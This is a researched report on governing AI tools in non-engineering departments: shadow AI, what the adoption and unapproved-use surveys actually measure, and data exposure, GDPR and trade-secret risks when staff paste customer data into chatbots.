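# Governing AI in Sales, Marketing and Other Non-Engineering Departments

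## How AI tools enter business departments

AI governance inside a firm is the set of rules, checks and records the firm uses to decide which AI systems its staff may use, for what purposes and with what data. Firms that build software usually have some governance of this kind for their engineers. Business departments are those whose main work is not building or running software, such as sales, marketing, customer service, human resources (HR) and finance. They tend to have less governance, and they now acquire AI tools without going through the engineers.

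American firms that use AI use it most often in sales and marketing. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT, so about 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing. The figures come from a US Census Bureau survey to which about 117,000 businesses responded. The response rate was only around 10%, so the true shares could differ if AI users were more or less willing than others to respond. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18% to 32%.

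The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites work by Bick and colleagues in which 7% of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services and 17% reported using it in any business function. A firm whose marketing team writes its emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Castellacci proposes looking at each application instead of classifying whole firms, where an application is a particular technology used for a particular purpose in a particular function. Governance should also work at this level, because one firm can have a purchased assistant, a feature that came with its email software and an agent that someone in HR built, and what the firm can check or undo differs for each.

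### Models, prompts and agents

Most of these tools use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether the shop takes back opened headphones, and the model has not been given the shop's policy, it produces the sort of answer that shops usually give, which may be wrong for this shop. Developers train models further to make accurate answers more likely, but the same procedure produces both true answers and fluent false ones.

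Firms commonly use two methods to fit a model's answers to their own business. The first is a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation and is normally hidden from the customer, such as "You answer questions about orders for this shop; pass complaints to a member of staff." The second is retrieval, in which software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the question, such as the returns policy, and gives them to the model along with the system prompt and the question. Because the prompt and the documents are written in ordinary language, someone in customer service can change the answers thousands of people get from an assistant by editing a paragraph or uploading an out-of-date policy, without involving a programmer.

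*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes AI agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. In an agent, software turns the model's output into actions, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model, which chooses the next step. Where a chatbot would explain the refund rule, an agent can look up the order, pay the refund and email the customer. To do this it needs connectors, which let an AI tool read from or write to another system, such as a mailbox or a customer database. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released openly in November 2024, is one standard for building them. Connectors also bring dangers that a plain chatbot mostly lacks, because they often rely on stored credentials (access tokens) and expose the agent to text that it may treat as an instruction (prompt injection).

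Software companies use the word "agent" loosely. An "onboarding buddy" that only answers new employees' questions from the staff handbook is closer to a chatbot with retrieval. It becomes an agent in the stricter sense once it can book their induction meetings or create their accounts.

### What engineering oversight supplies

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues recommended practices for secure software development. The practices are voluntary for private firms, and many engineering teams fall short of them, but they show what a department gives up when it bypasses its engineers.

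When a developer wants to change how a shop's website calculates refunds, someone checks the new software, including any parts from outside suppliers, against the firm's written security requirements (security review). The team tests the change before release in a setup that resembles the real one. Only people and programs that need the code can reach it (access control), a principle called least privilege. The project has a code owner, a named person or team who must approve other people's changes and whom others can ask when something breaks. The system records each change against an individual account, and logs of what the software did let the team reconstruct events afterwards. The team can release the change to a few users first and, if it fails, return to the last version that worked (a rollback).

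Some of these controls are harder to apply to AI than to ordinary code. A refund calculation can be checked against one exact answer, but a refund chatbot has to be tested on the many ways customers phrase the same question. This is a reason for more testing, but business departments often do less.

### Five routes into a department

The simplest way for an AI tool to enter a department is through an employee's personal account. A marketing assistant with a campaign to draft opens a free chatbot in a browser, pastes in the product brief and some customer comments, and asks for five emails. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Barriers, High Stakes* that earlier general-purpose technologies required the firm to spend on equipment and training, while an employee can reach generative AI through a web page at little or no cost. In their 2024 survey of nearly 10,000 employees in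 Germany, only about a third of AI users reported that their employer had introduced their main tool. When employees use personal accounts, all six controls are usually missing. The firm has not examined the service, has no log of what was entered, and cannot close the account when the employee leaves. A manager may still read the emails before they go out, but this does not protect the customer comments already pasted into the chatbot.

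The same chatbot can also come in under supervision through ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version that the customer firm administers centrally. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked messages in these workspaces to job titles and found that marketing and communications workers send more messages than executives do. All the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells the product, or had a paid contract with it. Their data exclude personal accounts, for which an employer would have no comparable record.

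A subscription on a company card is a little more visible. A sales manager might pay monthly for a lead-scoring service. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst*, a 2025 paper on small firms, describes software that analyses the characteristics and behaviour of each lead, or potential customer, and assigns a "propensity to buy" score so that salespeople can call the most likely buyers first. To get these scores, the manager has to upload the customer list or connect the customer database.

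The payment leaves a transaction record. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) mentions an index that uses such records from over 50,000 US business clients to measure the share of businesses that paid for an AI product. A finance department can search its own card statements in the same way. The statements will show the supplier's name and the amount, but the department will still have to ask which data went to the supplier and who can log in. The cardholder is at least loosely responsible for the tool. The steps teams most often skip when they buy this way are security review and testing, so they may start following the scores before anyone has compared them with past sales. Cancelling the subscription stops the scoring but does not by itself retrieve the customer list from the supplier.

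AI also arrives inside software the firm already has. When an account manager joins a video call, for example, the meeting software may offer to take notes and summarise the conversation. Google (2025) added its Gemini assistant to the Business and Enterprise plans of Workspace, its office software, stopped selling it as a separate add-on and adjusted the plans' prices. Gemini features in Gmail, Docs, Meet and Chat are on by default, according to Google, and in some editions administrators can turn them off service by service. But with Gemini off in Drive and Docs, an employee can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they own.

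Microsoft has done something similar with the models behind its Copilot assistant. In December 2025 it gave administrators a switch for models from Anthropic, and on January 7, 2026 it set the switch to on for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. The next change came with half the notice. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a message to administrators dated July 9, gave them until July 24 to opt out before models that OpenAI itself operates turned on automatically. (A subprocessor is a company that handles customers' data on behalf of the main supplier.)

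A built-in feature keeps more of the engineering controls than a personal account does. Gemini retrieves only what the user already has permission to see, and an administrator can usually reverse the change. But the feature itself goes unreviewed, because the firm assessed the software when it bought it, perhaps years before the AI feature existed, and a default setting doesn't require anyone to make a new decision. Crowe's *Hidden Intelligence* says embedded AI often arrives outside procurement review. This is a consultancy's impression rather than a count, but the default settings at Google and Microsoft make it easy to believe. Very often, nobody in the sales team is accountable for a wrong call summary either.

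Staff can now build their own AI tools without writing code. Microsoft tells its customers that "anyone can create an agent" by describing it in words, and offers examples for HR, marketing and customer service. Following the steps in Microsoft's *Build your first agent with Agent Builder*, an HR officer who wants help screening applicants could describe the agent's purpose, answer a few questions, connect documents such as the job description and hiring guidelines, test the agent, and select "Create". The officer could then keep it private or share it with some colleagues or the whole organisation.

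The person who wrote the agent's instructions also tests it. Trying the agent on a few CVs will show whether it runs, but to learn whether it passes over good candidates, the officer would need a set of past applications and a careful second reading of them. Microsoft's platform supplies some of the missing controls. Agents follow each user's existing permissions, and administrators can decide by group who may create, use or share them (Microsoft, 2025). Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* describes a further step in which staff submit an agent to IT administrators for review before it enters the company's internal catalogue. That review helps only with agents that someone submits, and an HR officer who shares a screening agent with two colleagues has less reason to ask for it, even though the agent affects applicants in the same way.

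Building AI tools appeals to departments because it is fast. Reworked's *Microsoft 365 Copilot App Builder, a no code AI app builder* reports that customer service teams create agents from company files and meeting transcripts "without waiting for integration cycles", so they also no longer wait for engineers to review the agents. Building also replaces some purchases. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in which 32% worked for organisations that had decided against buying software because they could build the functions with AI coding agents. It is unclear how many of those builders work outside engineering, but each such decision removes a purchase that a procurement team might have examined.

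Departments often hire an outside vendor to build a customer-facing assistant. For example, the head of customer service wants a chatbot to answer refund questions, and the vendor writes the system prompt, loads the help pages for retrieval and connects a model that a third company trained. There is normally a contract, and a competent vendor will have its own security review, logs and means of rollback, but dividing the work between vendor and firm can leave gaps. For services that another company hosts, Booth and colleagues recommend an agreement that specifies which party is responsible for each practice and how the provider will show that it complies. Without one, the vendor may test that the chatbot replies promptly and stays polite, while only the firm knows whether its answers about refunds are right. If the firm later changes its refund policy or the vendor changes the model, the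 answers can change without anyone repeating the tests.

### Provider and deployer

Under the European Union's AI Act, a firm's legal duties depend partly on whether it is a provider or a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. "Vendor" is a looser commercial term for whoever sells or configures the tool, whether or not they built the model inside.

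A firm that subscribes to a lead-scoring service or leaves meeting summaries switched on is a deployer, and the software company is the provider. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a firm whose HR officer builds a screening agent may be both its provider and its deployer. A firm that has a vendor develop a refund assistant and runs it under the firm's own brand also seems to fit the definition of a provider. If a marketing assistant uses a personal chatbot account for work without the firm's knowledge, it is hard to tell from the definition of a deployer alone whether the firm is using the system "under its authority".

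## What counts as shadow AI and how common it is

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work outside their organisation's approved systems and processes. A typical user is a marketing assistant who drafts campaign emails in a personal chatbot account without telling anyone at the firm. Employees can use shadow AI without breaking any rule. For example, if a firm has approved no AI tools and written no AI policy, every question an employee asks a chatbot about work counts as shadow AI. Researchers who ask about approval can therefore get a different answer from those who ask about rule-breaking, even in the same firm.

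### Shadow IT, personal accounts and unapproved purposes

Shadow IT is an older and broader term than shadow AI. Silic and Back, quoted by Canale and Soulis, define it as any hardware, software or other solution that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. If a sales team keeps its leads in an online database the IT department doesn't know about, it is using shadow IT. Most shadow AI is also shadow IT. But approving an AI tool leaves more questions open about how it may be used than approving a database does, because the same general-purpose assistant can rewrite an advertisement or rank job applicants.

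Using an approved tool can still count as shadow AI if the firm never approved the purpose. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. One leader described staff using approved technology, and data they had permission to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Similarly, an HR officer who builds a screening agent on the company's own Microsoft platform is using shadow AI if the firm approved the platform only for drafting and searching documents. If the approval covers the tool but doesn't specify purposes, it is hard to say whether the officer has gone outside it.

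*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) treats bring-your-own AI as a distinct form of shadow AI in which employees log in with personal accounts, outside the firm's identity and security controls. But bring-your-own AI is not shadow AI if the firm expressly allows it, for example by letting copywriters use their own subscriptions for public material. Some firms merely tolerate personal subscriptions. At one of the Australian operators, a leader planned to get rid of them once Microsoft's Copilot arrived. Such toleration is not approval under the definition, though an employee could easily mistake it for approval.

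### Hard cases

A sales team that writes proposals with a chatbot without telling IT is using shadow AI, even if its manager knows and is pleased with the results. The exception is when the firm has given managers the power to approve tools, as some do. One interviewee in the Australian study described "freedom within boundaries", which let organisational units use their own discretion in trying out AI. In other firms, the manager can judge whether the proposals are good but probably doesn't know what the chatbot company does with the customer details in them.

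Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count AI features added to already approved products as shadow AI, even though no employee has bypassed approval. They call this "unassessed capability expansion", and their interviewees complained that vendors switched features on before security teams had looked at them. The shadow AI label fits if the firm approved the product only as it stood on the day of purchase. If the approval also covered whatever the supplier might add, the use is approved but unassessed. Either way, the fix has to come from whoever manages the supplier and the settings, and disciplining employees for using the feature would achieve nothing.

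An employee whose firm licenses ChatGPT Enterprise may still use a free personal ChatGPT account for a work question. This is both shadow AI and bring-your-own AI, because the firm approved only the version it administers. Surveys probably miss some of this use, since the employee may believe that ChatGPT is approved and answer accordingly.

The last case involves people outside the firm, such as a contractor's staff who paste a client's customer complaints into an AI tool to summarise them. Silic and Back's definition covers only employees, and the contractor may well have approved the tool. But unless the contract allows this use, AI is processing the client's data outside the client's approved processes, so it makes sense to count it as shadow AI. The client will have to control it through the contract, and a survey of its own employees will not detect it.

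### What the surveys counted

Most published figures come from companies with something to sell. In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, the company's UK chief executive argues that only "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells, offers the privacy and security organisations need. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* follows its survey results with an advertisement for Lenovo's managed devices and security service. PagerDuty, which published *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), sells software for handling IT failures, and LexisNexis, which published *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), sells research tools. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* summarises a survey by Cybernews, a security news site.

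The largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Academics led it, but KPMG sells advice on AI. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) also comes from a university project but has a much smaller sample.

| Survey | When, and who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025; employees who use AI, in 47 countries | Have used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
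| Microsoft | October 2025; 2,003 UK employees | Have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | August 2025; 1,003 employed US adults | Use AI tools their employer has not approved | 59% |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026; 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in 12 countries | Use AI beyond the IT department's oversight | Up to one third |
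| LexisNexis | Published 2026; 1,400 professionals | Use generative AI tools without formal approval | 53% |
| PagerDuty | Published June 2026; 1,250 office staff outside IT, at firms with revenue of $500 million or more | Have used AI at work although they believed company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| MIT NANDA | 2025; interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders | Companies whose workers regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% of companies |

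Much of the spread comes from whom the percentage describes. The Melbourne study surveyed over 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Its 44% figure applies only to employees who use AI. Since 27% of employees said they never intentionally use it at work, the figure equals roughly 32% of all employees. The 44% also includes the 13% of AI users who answered "rarely". Without them, the figure drops to 31% of AI users, or about 23% of all employees.

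The best-known high figure is also lower as a share of all knowledge workers. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Only 75% of the knowledge workers in the study used generative AI, so just under 60% of all knowledge workers in the study brought their own tools. Some of them may have had their employer's approval, so the figure doesn't measure unapproved use.

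Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Microsoft's 71% counts everyone who has ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work, even once, while 51% do so every week. PagerDuty also asked about any past use, and its *63% of UK Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026) provides a British result to compare with Microsoft's. The two results are not far apart, given that PagerDuty surveyed only 250 British respondents, all office staff at large firms, and its margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

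Using AI without approval is easy to confuse with breaking a policy. In the LexisNexis survey, 53% used generative AI without formal approval, but 28% said their organisation had no policy on it and 42% were unsure whether one existed, so many of the 53% can't have been knowingly breaking a rule. PagerDuty counted only people who believed that policy forbade what they did, yet its figure was higher. Its respondents were all office workers at large firms, where AI is more common and written rules probably are too, so the wording of the questions alone does not explain the differences between the figures.

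The Cybernews figure depends heavily on whether a manager's support counts as the firm's approval. Of the 59% who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces* reports that another 16% said their manager did not care. Workers with a supportive manager therefore made up about 34% of everyone in the survey. Counting that support as approval would lower the share using unapproved tools from 59% to about 25%.

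Lenovo's figure is the hardest to interpret. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives it as "between one-fifth and one-third" of workers, an odd result for a single survey question. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that employers provided no AI tools to 22% of the AI users surveyed and no training to 31%. These numbers are close to the ends of the range, so Lenovo may have inferred the range from them instead of asking people whether IT knew about their tools. The "70%" in Lenovo's headline is the share of employees who use AI every week, with or without oversight.

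MIT NANDA's 90% figure is a share of companies. An employer of 5,000 people counts towards it whether a handful of them or all of them regularly use personal chatbots. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, correctly reported the finding as "workers at more than 90% of companies". A day later, the Allwork.Space headline *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025) presented it as a share of workers. Something similar happened to a survey by the software company ManageEngine. APMdigest reports that 60% of employees were using unapproved tools more than they had a year earlier, while ITOps Times reports that 60% were using them at all.

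Another widely quoted figure, the 61% of AI users in the Melbourne study who had avoided revealing their use, doesn't measure shadow AI because it includes people who hid their use of approved tools. An employee who lets colleagues think they wrote a report that the firm's own licensed assistant drafted would count toward the 61%.

Together, the surveys make it likely that more than half of office staff at large firms have at some point used AI their employer had not approved. The share who do so regularly is less certain, perhaps between a quarter and a half. The Melbourne researchers point out that people may under-report it even in anonymous surveys, but several of the surveys' sponsors benefit from a high number.

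In interviews, leaders at 26 of the 27 Australian operators also described shadow AI as common. Some guessed that 80 or 90% of people used it, but the interviews don't provide a better estimate. The leaders reported no unapproved AI agents, though they may not have known about them. One leader found out that staff were building their own retrieval systems only when the staff wanted to share them.

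Reliable figures for individual departments are hard to find. PagerDuty's survey comes closest because it excludes IT staff, but its headline result combines all other employees. The Melbourne study groups sales workers with clerical and service workers. It does compare industries, and found no difference between them in careless or inappropriate use after adjusting for how often people used AI. Microsoft reports that 22% of respondents had used consumer assistants for finance-related tasks, but these could include a marketing manager checking a budget. The Australian interviewees described shadow AI as spread across the whole organisation. None of this is a firm reason to watch marketing more closely than HR, or the reverse.

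### Why staff use unapproved tools

In Microsoft's survey, 28% gave the lack of an approved tool as a reason for using consumer AI. The Australian operators had trouble keeping up with demand because approved tools cost money and some of the firms plan their spending in four- or five-year cycles. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey of over 2,000 Americans by a research institute, found that people with an employer-paid subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free accounts. Having a paid tool may lead employees to do more of their work in an account the firm controls, or employers may buy subscriptions for the people who already use AI most.

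Many more employees have an approved tool but prefer another. Cybernews found that 52% of employees had approved AI tools from their employers, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. MIT NANDA describes a corporate lawyer whose organisation had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. She kept returning to ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide the conversation until she had what she needed, while the purchased tool produced rigid summaries, even though its vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. She did not trust ChatGPT with high-stakes contracts because it did not remember clients' preferences or learn from her earlier edits.

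Another reason is familiarity. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them in their personal lives, a larger share than cited the lack of an approved tool. Buying a better tool may not change this quickly. One Australian leader said that staff were already using ChatGPT when the organisation's policies arrived, and had continued to do so. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found more generally that approved assistants reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

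Work pressure also plays a part. The Australian interviewees said staff turned to AI to save time on drafting and summarising and to meet deadlines. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless or inappropriate AI use, with a modest correlation of 0.31. This measure of use includes accepting AI output without checking it as well as breaking policy. Strain may lead people to take shortcuts, but the survey cannot rule out that some other feature of the job causes both.

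Employees often do not know the rules. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it did. Cybernews found that 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 16% said their company actively encouraged it. An employee who pastes a sales report into a chatbot may therefore be making a reasonable guess about what the firm wants.

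### Why senior people do it more

In surveys, senior people are more likely than other employees to use unapproved AI tools, even though they help write the rules and answer for the results. According to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*, 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. The 93% is imprecise because the sample of 1,003 working adults can't have included many executives, but the gap is wide.

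Part of the explanation may be that managers use AI more. But the Melbourne researchers controlled for how often people used AI and still found that higher earners were more likely to break AI policies. Income accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and it is a rough measure of seniority. The researchers suggest that higher earners may feel their seniority or their understanding of AI "gives them license to decide how best to use AI", and that early users formed habits before any guidelines existed.

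Office staff are often confident too. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team that manages AI at their company. A senior manager who believes this is freer to act on it, because fewer people can object. Senior and junior staff may also have different priorities. TechRadar's *Is shadow AI a threat to your business* describes a survey by the security company BlackFog in which more executives and senior leaders than junior staff believed that speed outweighs privacy and security.

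Several of the Australian interviewees described organisations in which staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, even where the formal rules had not yet been updated. A sales director who praises a proposal and mentions that a chatbot wrote half of it signals to the team that this is acceptable, regardless of the policy.

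## What data leaves the firm when staff use AI tools

Suppose a sales assistant has to write to 400 customers whose contracts are about to run out. The customer list has names, email addresses, prices paid and remarks such as "unhappy with support, may leave". The assistant pastes it into ChatGPT and asks for a suitable email to each customer. People often use the term "data leak" for any of four events that can follow. The firm discloses the list to the vendor when the assistant submits the prompt. The vendor may retain a copy for some period. It may also use the list to train its models. Finally, someone outside both companies may see the list. Disclosure happens every time, while the other three depend on the type of account, its settings and what the sales assistant does next.

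### The list in a personal account

If the assistant uses a personal ChatGPT account, the list goes to systems run by OpenAI and its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. OpenAI lets a limited number of its staff and contractors read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of model improvement prevents access only for the last of these purposes. OpenAI says that it logs all such access and doesn't share conversations with advertisers. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", and most customer lists fit that description fairly well.

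According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat, archived or not, stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for removal from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If the assistant uploaded the list as a spreadsheet, ChatGPT may have saved the file separately, in which case deleting the chat doesn't delete the file. The firm can't delete the chat or the file itself because the account belongs to the employee.

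The exception for legal reasons has already been applied. WitnessAI's *Does ChatGPT store your data*, a blog post by a company that sells controls on AI use, describes a 2025 US court order that made OpenAI keep deleted and temporary chats from certain accounts for roughly five months. The order arose from The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which did not involve the people whose chats were kept. If an assistant had deleted the customer list from one of those accounts that June, OpenAI would still have kept it.

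Training is the stage that worries people most. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train its models on content from its services for individuals unless they opt out. The opt-out covers new conversations, so opting out later may not protect data that staff have already entered. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked users of its Claude chatbot to choose whether it could train on their chats, and extended data retention to five years for those who agreed.

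Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the list becomes slightly more probable. It does not put the list in a store where other users can look it up. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, but mostly passages that occurred many times, so a model is unlikely to reproduce a list that appeared once. If it did, the firm would have no practical way to get the list removed from the model. Deleting the chat does not undo earlier training.

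### Exposure without an attacker

Outsiders can get the list by breaking into the employee's account or the vendor's systems, or by using stolen access tokens if the chatbot is connected to other software. An employee can also publish it by accident. To show a colleague how to generate similar emails, the sales assistant might naturally press ChatGPT's share button, which creates a web link to the whole conversation, including the pasted list.

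In 2025 ChatGPT's share button also offered to make the conversation visible to search engines. Fast Company, a business magazine, then found over 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, according to Search Engine Journal. Some contained names, CVs and confidential work content. Days later, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 shared conversations. They included what appeared to be the texts of non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts.

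Users had to opt in, and OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear" but then withdrew the option. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) quotes the company's security chief, who called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Some users had probably ticked the box believing that they were only sending the chat to a friend. Even a careful employee could have been misled, because Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* found that as late as April 2025, OpenAI's help page had told users that search engines did not index shared links.

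The pages became public without a break-in and for a reason unrelated to AI training, so opting out of training would not have helped. Cleanup was only partly possible. Google can drop a page from its results, but according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, the page may still appear in other search engines, and only the site's owner can take it off the web. Neither step deletes the researcher's copy.

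Much the same thing happened to Claude a year later. In July 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's results included Claude conversations, some reportedly containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Claude had no box to tick, and Anthropic said that shared links become searchable only after someone posts them where a search engine can see them, such as a discussion forum, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Anthropic also said that it blocks search engines from crawling its site, but this evidently did not keep the pages out of the results. Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) found that unshared chats were unaffected and that the indexed links seemed to be gone.

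In *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was unimpressed by Anthropic's position, which he summed up as "it's not their problem". Who is responsible hardly matters to an employer, because the data is exposed either way. An employee who posts a link to a chat on a forum to ask why the emails in it sound stiff also publishes the customer list in that chat.

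### The same list in a business account

OpenAI also sells smaller teams ChatGPT Business, which gives the firm less control than ChatGPT Enterprise. With either version, the firm still discloses the list to OpenAI, but what happens to the list afterwards is different.

| | Personal account | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Same by default | Same by default, but the firm can set a limit of 90 days or more |
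| Training | Allowed unless the user opts out | Off unless the firm opts in | Off unless the firm opts in |
| Who can open a shared link | Anyone who has it | Members of the firm's workspace | The firm can switch shared links off |

The biggest improvements with ChatGPT Business are in training and sharing. If an employee sends a shared link to someone outside the firm or posts it on a forum, outsiders who open it see only a message that they don't have access, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. The firm can't switch off shared links altogether, but a link that only colleagues can open is a much smaller risk.

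Business plans improve retention less than a buyer might expect. OpenAI saves chats indefinitely by default on both Business and Enterprise. It lets customers control retention on Enterprise and its education and healthcare plans but does not list Business among them, so a small firm has to rely on each employee to delete what they pasted. Anthropic allows a shorter limit than OpenAI. Its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* gives a minimum of 30 days, but a chat moved into a project follows the project's retention period instead. A customer list in that chat could therefore outlast the limit the firm set for ordinary chats.

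A business account doesn't necessarily let the firm see what its staff have pasted into the AI tool. On ChatGPT Business, each user's history is private unless they share it, and the firm can't export the workspace's data. If the sales manager suspects someone has put the customer list into the firm's ChatGPT account, asking the staff may be the quickest way to find out.

The data terms depend on the type of plan, not on who pays for it. If a sales manager buys an individual ChatGPT subscription with a company card, OpenAI may train on what the team enters unless someone changes the setting. An employee with both a work account and a personal one can also paste company data into the wrong one, since the two look much alike.

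### Customers' personal data

The names and email addresses on the list are personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though the customers gave them for business purposes. Under the GDPR, the firm is the list's controller, meaning it decides why and how to process the data. A vendor that uses the list only to produce the emails the firm asked for is a processor, meaning it processes the data on the firm's behalf.

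Article 28 requires a controller to have a binding contract with any processor it uses. The contract must state what data the processor handles, why, and for how long. It must also require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, get permission before involving other processors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. OpenAI offers business customers such a contract, called a Data Processing Addendum, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

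A firm without this contract is in breach from the first upload, even if the vendor keeps the customer list perfectly secure. The contract stops the vendor from using the customers' data for its own ends. Without it, the list's safety depends on the vendor's goodwill and on settings that the vendor can change. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though actual fines are usually far smaller.

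Using a personal account creates a different and probably worse legal problem. A vendor that trains its own models on the list is choosing its own purpose for the data, which makes it a controller for that use. Because the firm has passed its customers' details to another controller, it needs a lawful basis for doing so and should have told customers who would receive their data. It also needs further safeguards if the data leaves the European Economic Area for a country whose protection EU law does not recognise as adequate. The sales assistant will have arranged none of this. Breaches of these rules fall under the GDPR's higher maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover.

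The firm can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming the assistant. The assistant was writing to the firm's customers for the firm's benefit, so the firm generally remains the controller, and the GDPR requires it to make sure that staff handle personal data only as instructed. The position would be different if an employee took the list to start a rival business, because they would be using it for their own purpose.

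Pasting the list may also count as a personal data breach, because the term includes unauthorised disclosure. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several breach reports about employees who had entered personal data into AI chatbots. In one, someone at a telecoms company had entered a file of customers' addresses. A controller has to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The firm may never learn of a disclosure made through an employee's personal account.

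### Trade secrets

The prices and remarks on the list may be trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". A list that anyone could compile from a public directory would not qualify, but knowing which customers are unhappy and what each pays could be worth a great deal to a competitor.

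A firm can share a trade secret with a supplier, such as a cloud provider, without losing legal protection if the supplier has to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no such obligation loses their property right in it. A business account with confidentiality terms should preserve that protection. A personal account is more doubtful, because OpenAI promises to limit access to users' content but also reserves the right to use it for its own models. If the secret turns up in Google's results, it may no longer be protected.

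Courts look at the firm's measures as a whole, so the firm probably won't lose its protection because one employee breaks a clear, enforced rule. Habitual use that managers tolerate is more dangerous. If the firm sues a former salesperson for taking the list to a competitor, the competitor's lawyers can ask how many salespeople pasted it into personal chatbots and what their manager did about it. In the Cybernews survey, most employees who used unapproved tools said their manager knew and approved, and the same answer in court could hurt the firm's case.

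Samsung is the best-known example of a company worried about its secrets. Its semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT in March 2023. Korean media reported that within about three weeks, two employees had pasted in confidential source code and another had entered an internal meeting transcript to turn into minutes. In early May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. Samsung told staff in a memo that it was worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it.

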